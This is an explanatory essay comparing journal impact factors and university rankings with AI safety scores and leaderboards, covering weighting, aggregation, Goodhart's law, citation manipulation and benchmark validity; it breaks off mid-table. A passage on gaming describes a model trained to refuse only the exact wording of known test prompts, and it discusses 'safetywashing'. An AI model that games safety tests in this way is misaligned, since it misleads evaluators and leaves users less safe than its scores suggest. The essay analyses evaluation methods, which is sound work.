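# What the failures of journal and university rankings teach about AI safety scores and leaderboards

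## How composite scores are built, in research and in AI safety

A composite score combines several measurements into one number, usually as a weighted average. Each measurement is an indicator, a quantity that stands in for something broader. For example, citations per paper can stand in for a journal's influence, and the share of harmful requests that an AI model refuses can stand in for the model's safety. University league tables are a familiar example of composite scores. Students consult them when they apply, and governments may act on them. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, worry that a policy maker might merge universities just because the most popular table favours large ones. People have ranked journals and universities for decades, so researchers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, have had plenty of time to work out what goes wrong.

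AI companies and AI models now get safety scores of much the same form as journal and university rankings. Nobody can directly observe the quality of a university or the safety of a model, so in both fields a compiler picks things that can be observed, assumes that they track quality or safety, and adds them up. We may therefore learn something about AI safety scores from experience with research rankings, but the AI scores don't necessarily have the same faults. For example, a journal metric can mislead because it counts citations over too few years, but a score from tests that one laboratory runs on every model in the same week cannot go wrong in that way. Each suspected fault needs evidence from the AI score itself.

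### From evidence to rank

The standard manual for building composite scores is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It deals mainly with country rankings and divides the work into ten steps, from developing a theory of the thing to be measured to presenting the results. In simplified form, builders choose indicators, put them on a common scale, weight them, combine them, and sort by the combined score.

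The choice of indicators largely determines what the score measures. Compilers tend to favour things that have already been counted, and the handbook warns that ignoring the parts of performance that are hard to measure can lead to bad policy.

Next comes the common scale. Citations per paper and the percentage of foreign students come in different units, and adding them raw would make no sense. The usual remedy is min-max rescaling:

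$$x = \frac{X - X_{\min}}{X_{\max} - X_{\min}}$$

Here $X$ is a unit's raw value, and $X_{\min}$ and $X_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values in the group. The worst unit scores 0 and the best scores 1, and many compilers multiply the scores by 100. When a low raw value is good, as with the rate at which a model refuses harmless questions, the compiler reverses the scale so that a higher score is always better.

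The formula's weakness is that the lowest and highest values set the scale for everyone. If five universities average 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 citations per paper, their rescaled scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If a sixth university with an average of 24 is added, the one with 8 falls from 1 to 0.2, though its own average hasn't changed. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* warns that outliers can become "unintended benchmarks" in this way. It mentions one fix, winsorisation, in which the compiler replaces the extreme value with the next highest.

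Then the compiler assigns each indicator a nominal weight, its official share of the total. There is no agreed method for choosing weights. Some compilers weight all indicators equally, some ask experts to divide a hundred points among them, and some derive the weights statistically from the data. The choice can greatly affect the ranking. The handbook applies five weighting methods to the same data, ranking 23 countries on eight indicators of technological achievement. Finland comes first under all five (once in a tie), but South Korea moves between second and sixth place, and Norway between fifth and sixteenth. Norway does best under a method that gives each country the weights that favor it most, and worst under one that bases weights on judgments of which indicator in each pair matters more.

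In a weighted average, the weights set an exchange rate between indicators. As Paruolo and colleagues explain, the ratio of two weights gives the amount of one indicator that makes up for losing a unit of the other. Readers naturally assume that a nominal weight measures an indicator's importance, but it often doesn't, for reasons that the university rankings illustrate.

The last step is to sort the scores into a ranking. This discards the distances between them, so a gap of a tenth of a point and a gap of ten points can both become a difference of one place.

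### Three ways to combine

Suppose the indicators $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are on a common scale and have weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that sum to 1. By far the most common way to combine them is the weighted mean:

$$M = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

The geometric mean multiplies where the weighted mean adds, and the weights become exponents:

$$G = x_1^{w_1} \cdot x_2^{w_2} \cdots x_k^{w_k}$$

The minimum ignores the weights and keeps only the worst result:

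$$L = \min(x_1, \dots, x_k)$$

Take two invented AI models. Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 45% of harmless ones, because it is jumpy and turns away anything that sounds suspicious. Model B manages 68% on both. With equal weights the scores are these:

| Formula | Model A (95, 45) | Model B (68, 68) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 70.0 | 68.0 | A |
| Geometric mean | 65.4 | 68.0 | B |
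| Minimum | 45.0 | 68.0 | B |

Every row uses the same evidence. Weights can also undo the effect of a formula. If whoever compiles the score gives refusals 70% of the weight, model A scores 75.9 on the geometric mean and returns to first place.

The formulas differ in how much compensation they allow, meaning how far a high result on one indicator can offset a low result on another. The weighted mean allows full compensation, the geometric mean allows some, and the minimum allows none. With full compensation, a useless model can score well. For example, a model that refuses every request scores 100 on refusals and 0 on harmless questions. If refusals carry 70% of the weight, its weighted mean is 70, which is higher than model B's.

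The OECD handbook gives a starker example with four equally weighted indicators. A country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same arithmetic mean as a country that scores 6 on all four, although the two would be very different places to live. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. One more point on a weak indicator raises the uneven country's geometric mean to 2.54, while one more point raises the even country's by only about a quarter of a point, so a geometric mean gives countries more incentive to improve where they are weak. It is awkward to combine with min-max rescaling, though, because the unit that comes last on any indicator gets a 0 there and therefore a 0 overall.

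According to the handbook, adding indicators together is legitimate only if the rate at which one would trade one indicator for another does not depend on the levels of the rest. It gives air pollution as a counterexample, because sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harm plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. Safety measures plausibly interact too. For example, a rule that lets staff halt a release is of little use in a company that never tests for dangerous capabilities, and the tests are of little use if no one can act on the results.

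Whether a high score in one area should offset a low score in another depends on how the composite is used. A university with superb research and middling teaching is good for many purposes, and an average of the two is a rough but fair summary. But someone who wants a model's help with a weapon will look for its weak spot, and high fairness scores won't stop them. This is a reason to rate a model by its lowest score instead of its average. However, a single badly made test can then determine a model's rank, and improving on any other test won't raise its rating.

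The handbook reports a standing dispute over whether to combine indicators at all. "Aggregators" think a composite score captures something real and gets the attention of the press and policy makers. "Non-aggregators", including some statisticians, would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators because they regard any weighting as arbitrary. The handbook does not settle the dispute, and recommends treating a composite score as a way to start a discussion.

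### Time windows, gaming and Goodhart's law

Whatever the formula, a score also depends on its time window, the period from which the evidence comes. A short window keeps the score current but lets a few unusual events dominate it. A long window makes the score steadier, but a journal or company keeps benefiting from what it did years ago. The window's closing date also matters, especially in a field that changes from month to month.

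The other is gaming, which means raising a score without improving the quality the score is meant to reflect. For instance, a developer could train a model to refuse the exact wording of well-known test prompts but comply just as often as before when users phrase the requests differently. This would raise the model's refusal rate without making its users any safer.

The general form of the worry is Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in Goodhart, 1984), which held that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The wording that people in AI like to repeat, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), in which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern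 discussed the auditing of research and teaching at British universities.

An indicator may track quality quite well before anyone cares about it. Once money or reputation depends on it, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not involve improving quality. The law predicts that the indicator will become less reliable but not by how much, so that has to be checked for each score. An indicator that a company can only raise by doing the desired thing, such as publishing a document that ought to be public, should hold up better than one with an easy shortcut.

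### Whether a score measures what it claims

Gaming damages an indicator that once worked, but an indicator may also have been flawed from the start. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it claims to measure. In AI, this question arises mostly about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined 445 language model benchmarks from the proceedings of leading AI conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so many of the reported wins could be due to chance. Roughly half tested an abstract quality, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. 38% reused material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which raises the risk that the answers were already in a model's training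 data.

The Joint Research Centre, co-author of the handbook on composite indicators, has also studied AI testing. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, and grouped the criticisms under nine headings. The problems they found include poor construct validity, gaming and "safetywashing", in which a developer presents ordinary technical progress as progress in safety. This is possible because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability. The paper also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. This suggests how much a high score is worth to a company, though the spending is not cheating.

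Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks whether or not anyone had complained about them, so their percentages give some indication of how common the weaknesses are, at least among benchmarks at the big conferences. Eriksson and colleagues started their review from well-cited critical papers and followed the references, which is a good way to find out what can go wrong but not how often it does.

Averaging several tests solves neither problem. It reduces random error, because lucky results on some tests tend to offset unlucky results on others, but it does not reduce error that the tests share. If five safety tests all partly reflect general capability, their average will too, and more precisely than any one of them.

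### Three kinds of AI aggregate

A company scorecard is a published set of grades for companies, based on their policies, disclosures and conduct. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies and assigned letter grades, which the institute averaged. Because these grades rate the company as a whole, one with excellent documents and a model with weak safeguards could still do well. The institute writes for both specialists and the general public. For business readers, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) related the grades to how well AI vendors govern themselves, and cautioned that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

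Averages of model safety tests measure the model's behaviour, not the company's. An early example, *HELM Safety* (2024) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), combined five benchmarks covering six kinds of risk, including violence, fraud and discrimination. One of the five is HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests in the version Stanford uses, with a classifier (a program that sorts text) that labels each reply as safe or unsafe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page now marks that test as saturated, meaning that scores have bunched so near the top that it hardly separates the best models. *Toward a safer future* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a newer average of five evaluations that balances refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. It is meant for users and decision-makers who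 are choosing a model. Regulators also rely on benchmarks, though not on these averages. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks help to determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

A leaderboard is a continuously updated ranking of models by test results or user votes. The best-known one based on votes is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better one. The operators use a very large number of these votes to estimate a rating for each model, with a win over a strong model counting for more than a win over a weak one. The votes record which replies people preferred, and safety affects them only if voters care about it, so Stanford CRFM reasonably listed Chatbot Arena among capability evaluations.

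Compilers of safety scores also build aggregates out of other aggregates. The Future of Life Institute decided which companies to grade using Arena's rankings of April 11, 2026, along with evidence of continued investment and a wish for regional balance. Four of the nine indicators in its section on current harms are results from benchmark collections, including HELM Safety. A developer that games HELM Safety could therefore also raise its company's grade from the institute, and one that games Arena could cause its company to be graded when it otherwise would not have been.

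## The Journal Impact Factor: a two-year average and how it was exploited

A lot can go wrong even with a ranking that uses only one indicator. The Journal Impact Factor is roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive in a year. Calculating it takes a single division, with no weights to argue about.

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Institute for Scientific Information, proposed the impact factor with Irving Sher in 1963. His institute published the first set of factors in 1975 in the Journal Citation Reports. *The Journal Impact Factor* (Larivière and Sugimoto, 2018) recounts that Garfield wanted to help librarians choose subscriptions and researchers find suitable places to publish. He did not propose it as a way to identify elite journals. But universities and governments came to use it for hiring, promotion and funding, and in China the cash award for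 a paper in *Nature* or *Science* could reach 20 times an annual salary. The company Clarivate now publishes the reports, which covered 22,643 journals in 2026.

### The formula and its denominator

The 2026 edition contains factors for 2025, which Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines as follows:

$$\text{JIF}_{2025} = \frac{\text{citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}{\text{number of citable items the journal published in 2023 and 2024}}$$

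"Citable" items are research articles and reviews. Editorials, letters and news pieces don't count in the denominator, but citations to them do count in the numerator. Suppose a journal's 200 citable items drew 600 citations, giving it a factor of 600/200 = 3.0. If Clarivate then reclassifies 50 of those items as editorial material, the factor rises to 600/150 = 4.0, although the papers and citations haven't changed.

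For most journals the mismatch matters little. Larivière and Sugimoto recomputed the 2016 impact factors counting only citations to citable items, and the results tracked the official ones closely (an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The mismatch matters more for journals with a lot of front matter. Citations to non-citable items made up 7% of *Nature*'s total and 9% of *Science*'s, over 5,000 citations each.

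Because the denominator depends on someone's judgement, journals have an incentive to negotiate over it. *The Impact Factor Game* (2006) describes how the editors of *PLoS Medicine* tried to understand the rules. While they discussed which of their article types were citable with Thomson Scientific, the owner at the time, the journal's prospective first impact factor moved between as much as 11, when only research articles counted, and less than 3, when almost everything in the magazine section did too. After a meeting, a phone call and many emails, the editors concluded that the company had no explicit process for deciding. They also listed tricks that other journals used to get articles out of the denominator, such as removing abstracts and making authors cut their references.

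Clarivate now publishes the features it uses to classify journal content, which include abstracts, author addresses, length and number of references. It classifies whole sections of a journal at a time, and no single feature decides the classification. Publishers can ask for items to be reclassified until August 1 each year. This is much better than the process the *PLoS Medicine* editors faced, but a journal can still restyle a section to change how it is classified. Any rate is similarly vulnerable to changes in what gets counted. For example, a model's refusal rate depends on who decides which test prompts are valid, and dropping a few that the model didn't refuse can raise it.

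### What two years leave out

The two-year window favours fields in which researchers cite new work quickly. Larivière and Sugimoto counted 30 years of citations to papers published in 1985. The first two years accounted for 16% of the citations in physics and 15% in biomedical research, but only 8% in the social sciences and 7% in psychology.

A longer citation window can reverse the order of two journals. In 2016 the medical journal *The Lancet* had an impact factor of 47.8, and the *American Sociological Review* had 4.4. Larivière and Sugimoto report an earlier comparison by Glänzel and Moed, in which *The Lancet*'s papers averaged more citations over two or three years but the sociology journal's papers averaged more over a longer period.

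Since 2007 the reports have also included a five-year factor, which counts citations to items from the previous five years. This gives more credit to fields where citations build slowly, but doesn't put them level with faster ones. Among the 1985 papers, psychology overtook physics only after the first five years, so a five-year window would still have put physics first. Some important papers get most of their citations after both windows have closed. *Content Factor* (Bernstein and Gray, 2012) gives the example of Robin Warren's 1983 paper in *The Lancet* on the bacterium behind most stomach ulcers, which later won him a Nobel Prize. Other papers cited it 37 times by the end of 1985, the last year in which it could count towards the journal's two-year factor, and more than 2,000 times afterwards.

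A longer window also does not correct for lower citation rates in some fields. In 2016 the average impact factor was 1.0 for mathematics journals and 3.5 for biomedical ones. Clarivate introduced a separate metric, the Journal Citation Indicator, in 2021 to address this. It compares each paper with others of the same field, age and type, but the two-year factor is still the one people quote.

### What an average reveals about one paper

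In 2010 the journal with the highest impact factor was *CA: A Cancer Journal for Clinicians*, at 94.33. It had published 42 citable items in the two preceding years, and its material from those years drew 3,962 citations. When Bernstein and Gray removed the two most cited papers, both annual compilations of cancer statistics, the factor fell to 8.07, so those two papers must have received more than 3,600 of the citations. Someone who published an ordinary article in the journal that year could still truthfully list an impact factor of 94 on a CV.

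This is an extreme case of a skew found in nearly all journals. Most papers in a journal get few citations and a handful get a great many, so the average is well above what the typical paper receives. *A simple proposal for the publication of journal citation distributions* (Larivière and colleagues, 2016) gave journals a method for showing the whole distribution next to the factor. The distributions it presented overlap extensively, even between journals with quite different factors. Larivière and Sugimoto later measured the skew in four biochemistry and molecular biology journals, with factors from 5.5 (*FASEB Journal*) to 30.4 (*Cell*). In each, between 28% and 29% of papers drew at least as many citations as the journal's factor. Across all journals the usual share was around 30%, and only 141 journals had a share of at least half.

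The skew also makes the factor unstable for small journals, because a highly cited paper's citations are divided among fewer items. *Impact Factor volatility to a single paper* (Antonoyiannakis, 2019) measured this effect for 11,639 journals. The most cited paper raised the factor by more than 0.5 points in 381 journals, and by more than 25% in 818. In one journal in ten, the top three papers together raised it by more than 50%. A small journal with a high factor therefore has a reason to stay small. A single paper can also raise a university's ranking, as Göttingen's position in the Leiden Ranking showed.

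The best-known protest against judging people by the impact factor is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, or DORA. A group of editors and publishers drew it up at a cell biology meeting in 2012. It opposes using the factor "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles", or in decisions on hiring, promotion and funding. By July 2017, nearly 13,000 people and 900 organisations had signed it, but Larivière and Sugimoto still found the factor central to research evaluation in 2018. Clarivate agrees with DORA on the principle, and its *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026) repeats that journal metrics are not for assessing individual papers or researchers.

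The statistical case against using the impact factor to judge single papers is less conclusive than many critics suppose. Waltman and Traag (2017), in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles*, argue that it rests on assumptions that one may or may not find reasonable. If a journal's referees accept papers of fairly similar value, and luck largely decides which of them get cited, then a paper's own citation count is mostly noise and the journal's average could be the better guide to its value. If referees are inconsistent and citations are informative, the paper's own count is the better guide. Skewed citations alone can't show which situation applies, though they do show that the factor is a poor forecast of how many citations a given paper will get.

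### Coerced citations and citation stacking

A journal can raise the numerator by publishing better papers, which is slow, or by getting authors to cite it. In a 2012 survey of nearly 7,000 scholars by Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong, 20% said that an editor had pressed them to add irrelevant references to the editor's journal, and most said they would comply to get published. *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research* (Fong and Wilhite, 2017) extended the survey to eighteen disciplines and found that 14.1% of over 12,000 respondents reported coercion. Only about one in nine of the scholars contacted replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the true rate could well be lower. Both surveys found coercion more common at journals with higher impact factors.

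Referees also ask for unnecessary citations, though usually for their own benefit. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* cites a survey of 220 researchers at an American health institute, in which 22.7% said reviewers had asked them to add unnecessary references to the reviewers' own work.

One editor can have a large effect on a journal's impact factor. Larivière and Sugimoto describe a 2017 case in which the editor of *Land Degradation & Development* also handled and reviewed papers for other journals. The editor suggested 622 extra references across 82 manuscripts, nearly all to *Land Degradation & Development*, whose impact factor had risen from 3.089 to 8.145 in one year.

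Self-citations are easy to count, but it is hard to judge how many are too many. On average, about 12% of a journal's citations come from the journal itself. The *Journal of High Energy Physics* got 50% of its citations from itself in 2016, which is unsurprising for a specialist journal that publishes much of the work in its area. Journals with the highest impact factors tend to have the lowest shares of self-citations, because far more papers are published outside a journal than in it.

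In citation stacking, a donor journal publishes papers that heavily cite a recipient journal, mostly its articles from the previous two years, which count toward its impact factor. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, examined cases that Clarivate had named. In 2023, 99.5% of the citations from the journal *Optik* to the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* fell inside the two-year window. Citations that a statistical test classed as excessive made up 83% of those the Ukrainian journal received, but under 6% of those *Optik* gave. A large donor can therefore greatly raise a small journal's impact factor without its own citations looking unusual.

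That imbalance helps explain why CIDRE, the leading open method for finding such groups, detected none of 15 pairs that Clarivate had named. In two well-documented cases, the method discarded the donor because stacking was such a small part of its output. Some of the donors' reference lists were also missing from the open data. For larger rings, *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals* (2026) argues that organised manipulation among minor journals shows up in dense clusters of mutual citation, which simpler citation counts can miss.

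### Did Clarivate's countermeasures work?

Clarivate's main sanction is suppression, which means withholding a journal's impact factor for a year. It and its predecessor have done this since 2008 to journals with abnormal citation patterns. To detect excessive self-citation, Clarivate compares a journal's rank with and without its citations to itself. To detect citation stacking, it checks how much of the recipient journal's numerator comes from one donor journal and how concentrated those citations are in the two-year window used to calculate the factor. Clarivate does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and publishers can appeal.

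The counts below come from The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a blog on scholarly publishing, and Retraction Watch (2024, 2025), a news site on research misconduct. Those for the latest year come from Clarivate slides by Delgado (2026), *Edición de 2026 del Journal Citation Reports*.

| Release | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals suppressed | 20 | 33 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 17 | 20 | 8 |

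This series is not a reliable measure of how much gaming took place. The peak in 2020 coincided with a change in method, when Clarivate stopped looking only for extreme outliers and began comparing journals with others in their own category. A company spokesperson attributed the 2024 rise partly to the addition of about 7,200 journals. The fall after 2020 may mean that editors were deterred, or that they found methods that are harder to detect. In any case, a journal's risk of suppression is small, since the eight suppressed in 2026 amount to about one journal in 2,800.

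Mohasel Arjomandi's audit offers some evidence that Clarivate acts late. He adapted CIDRE's test to look only at recipients, and it flagged *Granular Computing* in every year from 2016 to 2020, while Clarivate first listed the journal based on 2023 data. Excluding two cases he had used to design the method, the test flagged 10 of 28 journals that Clarivate listed for stacking, compared with 3.4% of journals in general. That 3.4% is about a thousand journals, many of which will have innocent explanations, such as citations between a society journal and its companion. The test had also flagged one of the six new cases on the next two years' lists, which could easily be chance. It is accurate enough to suggest which journals a person should investigate, but not to prove misconduct.

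Clarivate doesn't publish its thresholds, which makes it harder for journals to stay just below them but also hard for outsiders to tell whether a decision was fair. In 2025, Clarivate suppressed *Chemical Methodologies* and Wiley's *Applied Organometallic Chemistry* for stacking. The first journal's publisher told Retraction Watch that the two simply covered the same research, and Wiley said its own investigation had found no integrity issues. Neither claim is easy to check, since citation data can show that a pattern is unusual but not what anyone intended.

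A stronger measure is to stop indexing a journal, which removes its impact factor for good. Clarivate did this to the medical journal *Cureus* after concerns about the quality of its articles. It also put the very large journal *Heliyon* on hold. According to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*, it lifted the hold after the publisher dealt with the problems, which included retracting more than 650 articles. Suppressing a journal's impact factor usually has a far less visible result.

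Clarivate's main rule change in 2025 was to stop counting citations to and from retracted papers in the numerator, though the papers themselves still count in the denominator. In its worked example, a small journal with 10 citations to 10 items loses two citations and drops from 1.0 to 0.8, while a large one loses four out of 4,810 and stays at 4.7. The overall effect was slight. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2025* puts the affected citations at about 20,000 of the 4.6 million in the previous year's edition, or 0.4%, and Retraction Watch reported that the change affected 1% of journals.

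Clarivate presented the rule as a precaution against future distortion, but its timing makes it weak. A paper's citations enter the factor only in the year the paper appears, and the rule excludes them only if the retraction is on record by December 31 of that year. If a fraudulent paper from March 2025 cites a journal forty times, the publisher has until the end of December to retract it, but Clarivate itself says that retractions typically take years.

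In 2025, Clarivate also stopped giving impact factors to partially indexed journals. The main change in the 2026 release was a "Forthcoming" label for journals with missing data, with no comparable change to the calculation.

Clarivate changed its rounding in response to a different complaint. Until 2023 it published factors to three decimal places, which avoided ties but implied a precision that the data didn't have. It now uses one decimal place, which creates more ties and so removes some, but not all, of the meaningless differences in rank. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Citation distribution* (2016) compared *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* and found averages of 8.147 and 7.856 citations per paper. The medians were both 6, and the middle half of papers in each journal had between 3 and 10 citations. Rounded to one decimal place, *eLife* would still rank higher, with 8.1 to 7.9.

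### Comparing journals within a field

The same comparison can be used to defend the factor. The Scholarly Kitchen argued that the full distributions showed two journals performing about equally, which anyone could have learned with much less work from their nearly equal factors. Most of the objections about citing habits don't apply if one compares only journals in the same field and year. Larivière and Sugimoto, who are critics of the factor, accept only this use. The year matters because factors inflate. The average rose from 1.1 in 1997 to 2.2 in 2016. Wiley announced that 58% of its journals had improved their factors between 2014 and 2015, but didn't mention that 56% of all journals had done so.

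Bernstein and Gray's survey is direct evidence against the defence. They asked 75 experienced authors in orthopaedic surgery to rate the importance of ten leading journals in their field on a scale of one to ten. The ratings had almost no correlation with the impact factor (0.08), but a correlation of 0.56 with the total number of citations to everything a journal had ever published.

This result is only weak evidence against the impact factor. With ten journals, a measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. All ten were top journals in the field, with factors between 2.1 and 4.0, so there was little difference for the experts' ratings to match. Surgeons may also rate a journal as important because it is old and large, and such journals tend to have more total citations. The survey does give a reason not to read much into a gap of half a point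 between good journals. A gap between 2 and 20 in the same field probably does reflect quality, but only in part, because a high factor itself seems to attract citations. When two journals published the same paper, the copy in the higher-ranked journal drew about twice as many citations.

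## The Shanghai and Times Higher Education rankings: what the weights do

Unlike the impact factor, a university ranking combines many indicators, so its compiler has to decide how much weight to give each one. The best-known world rankings are the Academic Ranking of World Universities, usually called the Shanghai ranking, and those published by two British companies, Times Higher Education and QS.

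Governments take these tables seriously. *Higher Education Rankings* (Saisana and D'Hombres, 2008) reports that President Nicolas Sarkozy wanted French universities to consolidate so that they would rise in the Shanghai ranking. According to *Should you believe in the Shanghai ranking?* (Billaut, Bouyssou and Vincke, 2009), he gave his higher education minister the goal in 2007 of getting two of them into the world's top 20 and ten into the top 100. In 2026 France had one university in the Shanghai top 20, in 13th place.

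### The three formulas

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University first published the *Academic Ranking of World Universities (ARWU)* in 2003, to find out how far China's universities were behind the world's best. ShanghaiRanking, a consultancy, now produces it. The ranking lists 1,000 universities and uses six indicators. The weights below come from the 2008 edition and still reproduce the totals in the 2026 table.

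| Indicator | Weight | Evidence used in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni with a Nobel Prize or Fields Medal (a mathematics prize) | 10% | Degrees since 1921 |
| Staff who won one of these prizes | 20% | Prizes since 1931 |
| Highly cited researchers | 20% | Clarivate's list of December 2025 |
| Papers in *Nature* and *Science* | 20% | 2021 to 2025 |
| Papers in two large citation indexes | 20% | 2025 |
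| The five scores above, per member of academic staff | 10% | As above |

On each indicator, the best university scores 100, and each other university's score is its value as a percentage of the best one's. The total is the weighted mean of these scores, rescaled so that the top university, Harvard, has 100.

The indicators also contain smaller weights. A recent staff prize counts in full, and older ones lose a tenth of their value for each decade of age. Social science papers count double. Billaut and colleagues call such choices arbitrary and ask why a prize's value should fall linearly. They also describe a dispute between two Berlin universities, both successors to the old University of Berlin, over which should get credit for Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize. The decision markedly affected each university's rank. Staff prizes from before 1931 no longer count, so the dispute no longer affects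 the ranking.

Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2027* (2026) combine 17 indicators in five groups: teaching (29.5%), research environment (29%), research quality (30%), international outlook (7.5%) and industry (4%). QS gives weight to nine indicators. The two are easier to compare if one regroups them by type of evidence:

| Type of evidence | Times Higher Education | QS |
|---|---|---|
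| Reputation surveys | 33% | 45% |
| Publications and citations | 35.5% | 20% |
| Ratio of staff to students | 4.5% | 10% |
| International staff, students and co-authors | 7.5% | 15% |
| Income | 10% | 0% |
| Doctorates | 7.5% | 0% |
| Patents | 2% | 0% |
| Graduates' employment | 0% | 5% |
| Sustainability | 0% | 5% |

### What justifies a weight?

Times Higher Education gives reasons for many of its indicators. For example, it includes research income because its experts thought it a valid measure, though it admits that the indicator is controversial, since national policy can affect it. But this doesn't explain why research income gets 5.5% of the weight while the ratio of staff to students gets 4.5%.

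QS has two indicators of international students. One is their share of all students, and the other also reflects how many nationalities they come from. QS gives almost the same reasons for both, but it weights the share at 5% and the version with nationalities at 0%, so the published reasons don't explain the difference.

Barari, Park and Paddock looked for better explanations of the weights when they wrote *International College Ranking Systems* (2025), a review for Vanderbilt University, which itself appears in such rankings. They found that internal experts set the Shanghai and Times Higher Education weights by judgement. QS says it bases its weights on a survey of students' priorities, but the reviewers could not find out how it turned the answers into percentages. The only rationale Billaut and colleagues could imagine for Shanghai's weights was that the first edition had five equally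 weighted indicators.

These choices matter a lot to some universities. Tsinghua University in Beijing came 18th in 2026, the best position in Asia, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *14 Shanghai universities rank among world's top 1,000* (2026). It scores 0 for staff prizes and 8.7 for alumni prizes. If one drops both prize indicators and keeps the rest of the table as published, Tsinghua rises 14 places to fourth, behind Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where the ranking began, rises from 27th to ninth, so the compilers are very unlikely to have chosen the prize indicators to favour their own university. Whether prizes for work done decades ago belong in a table of today's best universities is a matter of judgement.

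### The dean's three indicators

Tsinghua's case shows that weights matter, but a large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence on the ranking. Paruolo and colleagues explain why with a story about a dean who scores her staff on publications ($x_1$), teaching ($x_2$) and administration ($x_3$). She wants all three to matter equally, so she takes the plain average:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{3}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$$

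She checks how much each indicator matters by squaring its correlation with the total score. The result, $R_i^2$, is the share of the variation in total scores that the indicator accounts for.

Suppose the three indicators are uncorrelated, but publications vary far more from person to person, with a variance of 7, while the other two each have a variance of 1. The average then has a variance of (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1. Publications have an $R^2$ of 7/9, or 0.778, and the other two have 1/9 each, or 0.111. (The paper prints 0.016 for these two, which must be a mistake, because the shares of uncorrelated indicators have to add up to 1.) Publications therefore matter seven times as much as teaching, although the weights are equal. If everyone teaches about the same number of hours, teaching can't have much effect on how their scores compare.

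The dean can fix this by rescaling the indicators to have the same variance. But suppose that teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are unrelated to either. Then the $R^2$ is 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the other two. Someone who does well in teaching tends to do well in administration too, so the two move the total in the same direction, and each matters about three times as much as publications.

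Adjusting the weights so that indicators matter equally can make a formula look unfair. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) give an example with two indicators in a talk, *Fallacies of rankings and ratings*. Equal weights give an $R^2$ of 0.83 for publications and 0.08 for hours of teaching. A dean changes the weights to 30% for publications and 70% for teaching, which makes the two matter almost equally, with $R^2$ values of about 0.42 and 0.43. A professor then reads the new formula and complains that the department disregards publishing.

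### Main effects in the 2008 rankings

The squared correlation assumes that the total rises in a straight line with the indicator. To avoid this assumption, Paruolo and colleagues measure effective importance by the main effect:

$$S_i = \frac{V\big(E(y \mid x_i)\big)}{V(y)}$$

Here $E(y \mid x_i)$ is the average total score of universities with a given value of indicator $i$, and $V$ is the variance. The numerator measures how much these averages vary with the indicator, and the denominator measures how much total scores vary overall. A main effect of 0.88 means that if all universities had the same value on that indicator, the variance of the total scores would fall by 88% on average. When the average total score changes linearly with the indicator, $S_i$ equals $R_i^2$. The main effects of correlated indicators can add up to more than 1, because the variance they share is counted for each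 of them.

They computed main effects for the 2008 editions of the Shanghai ranking and of the ranking in what was then the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. The last column below shows each main effect divided by the sum of the main effects for its ranking, so that it can be compared with the nominal weight.

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Main effect | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shanghai** | | | |
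| Alumni prizes | 10% | 0.65 | 14% |
| Staff prizes | 20% | 0.72 | 16% |
| Highly cited researchers | 20% | 0.85 | 19% |
| *Nature* and *Science* papers | 20% | 0.88 | 19% |
| Indexed papers | 20% | 0.70 | 15% |
| Performance per staff member | 10% | 0.76 | 17% |
| **Times Higher** | | | |
| Academics' opinion | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Employers' opinion | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
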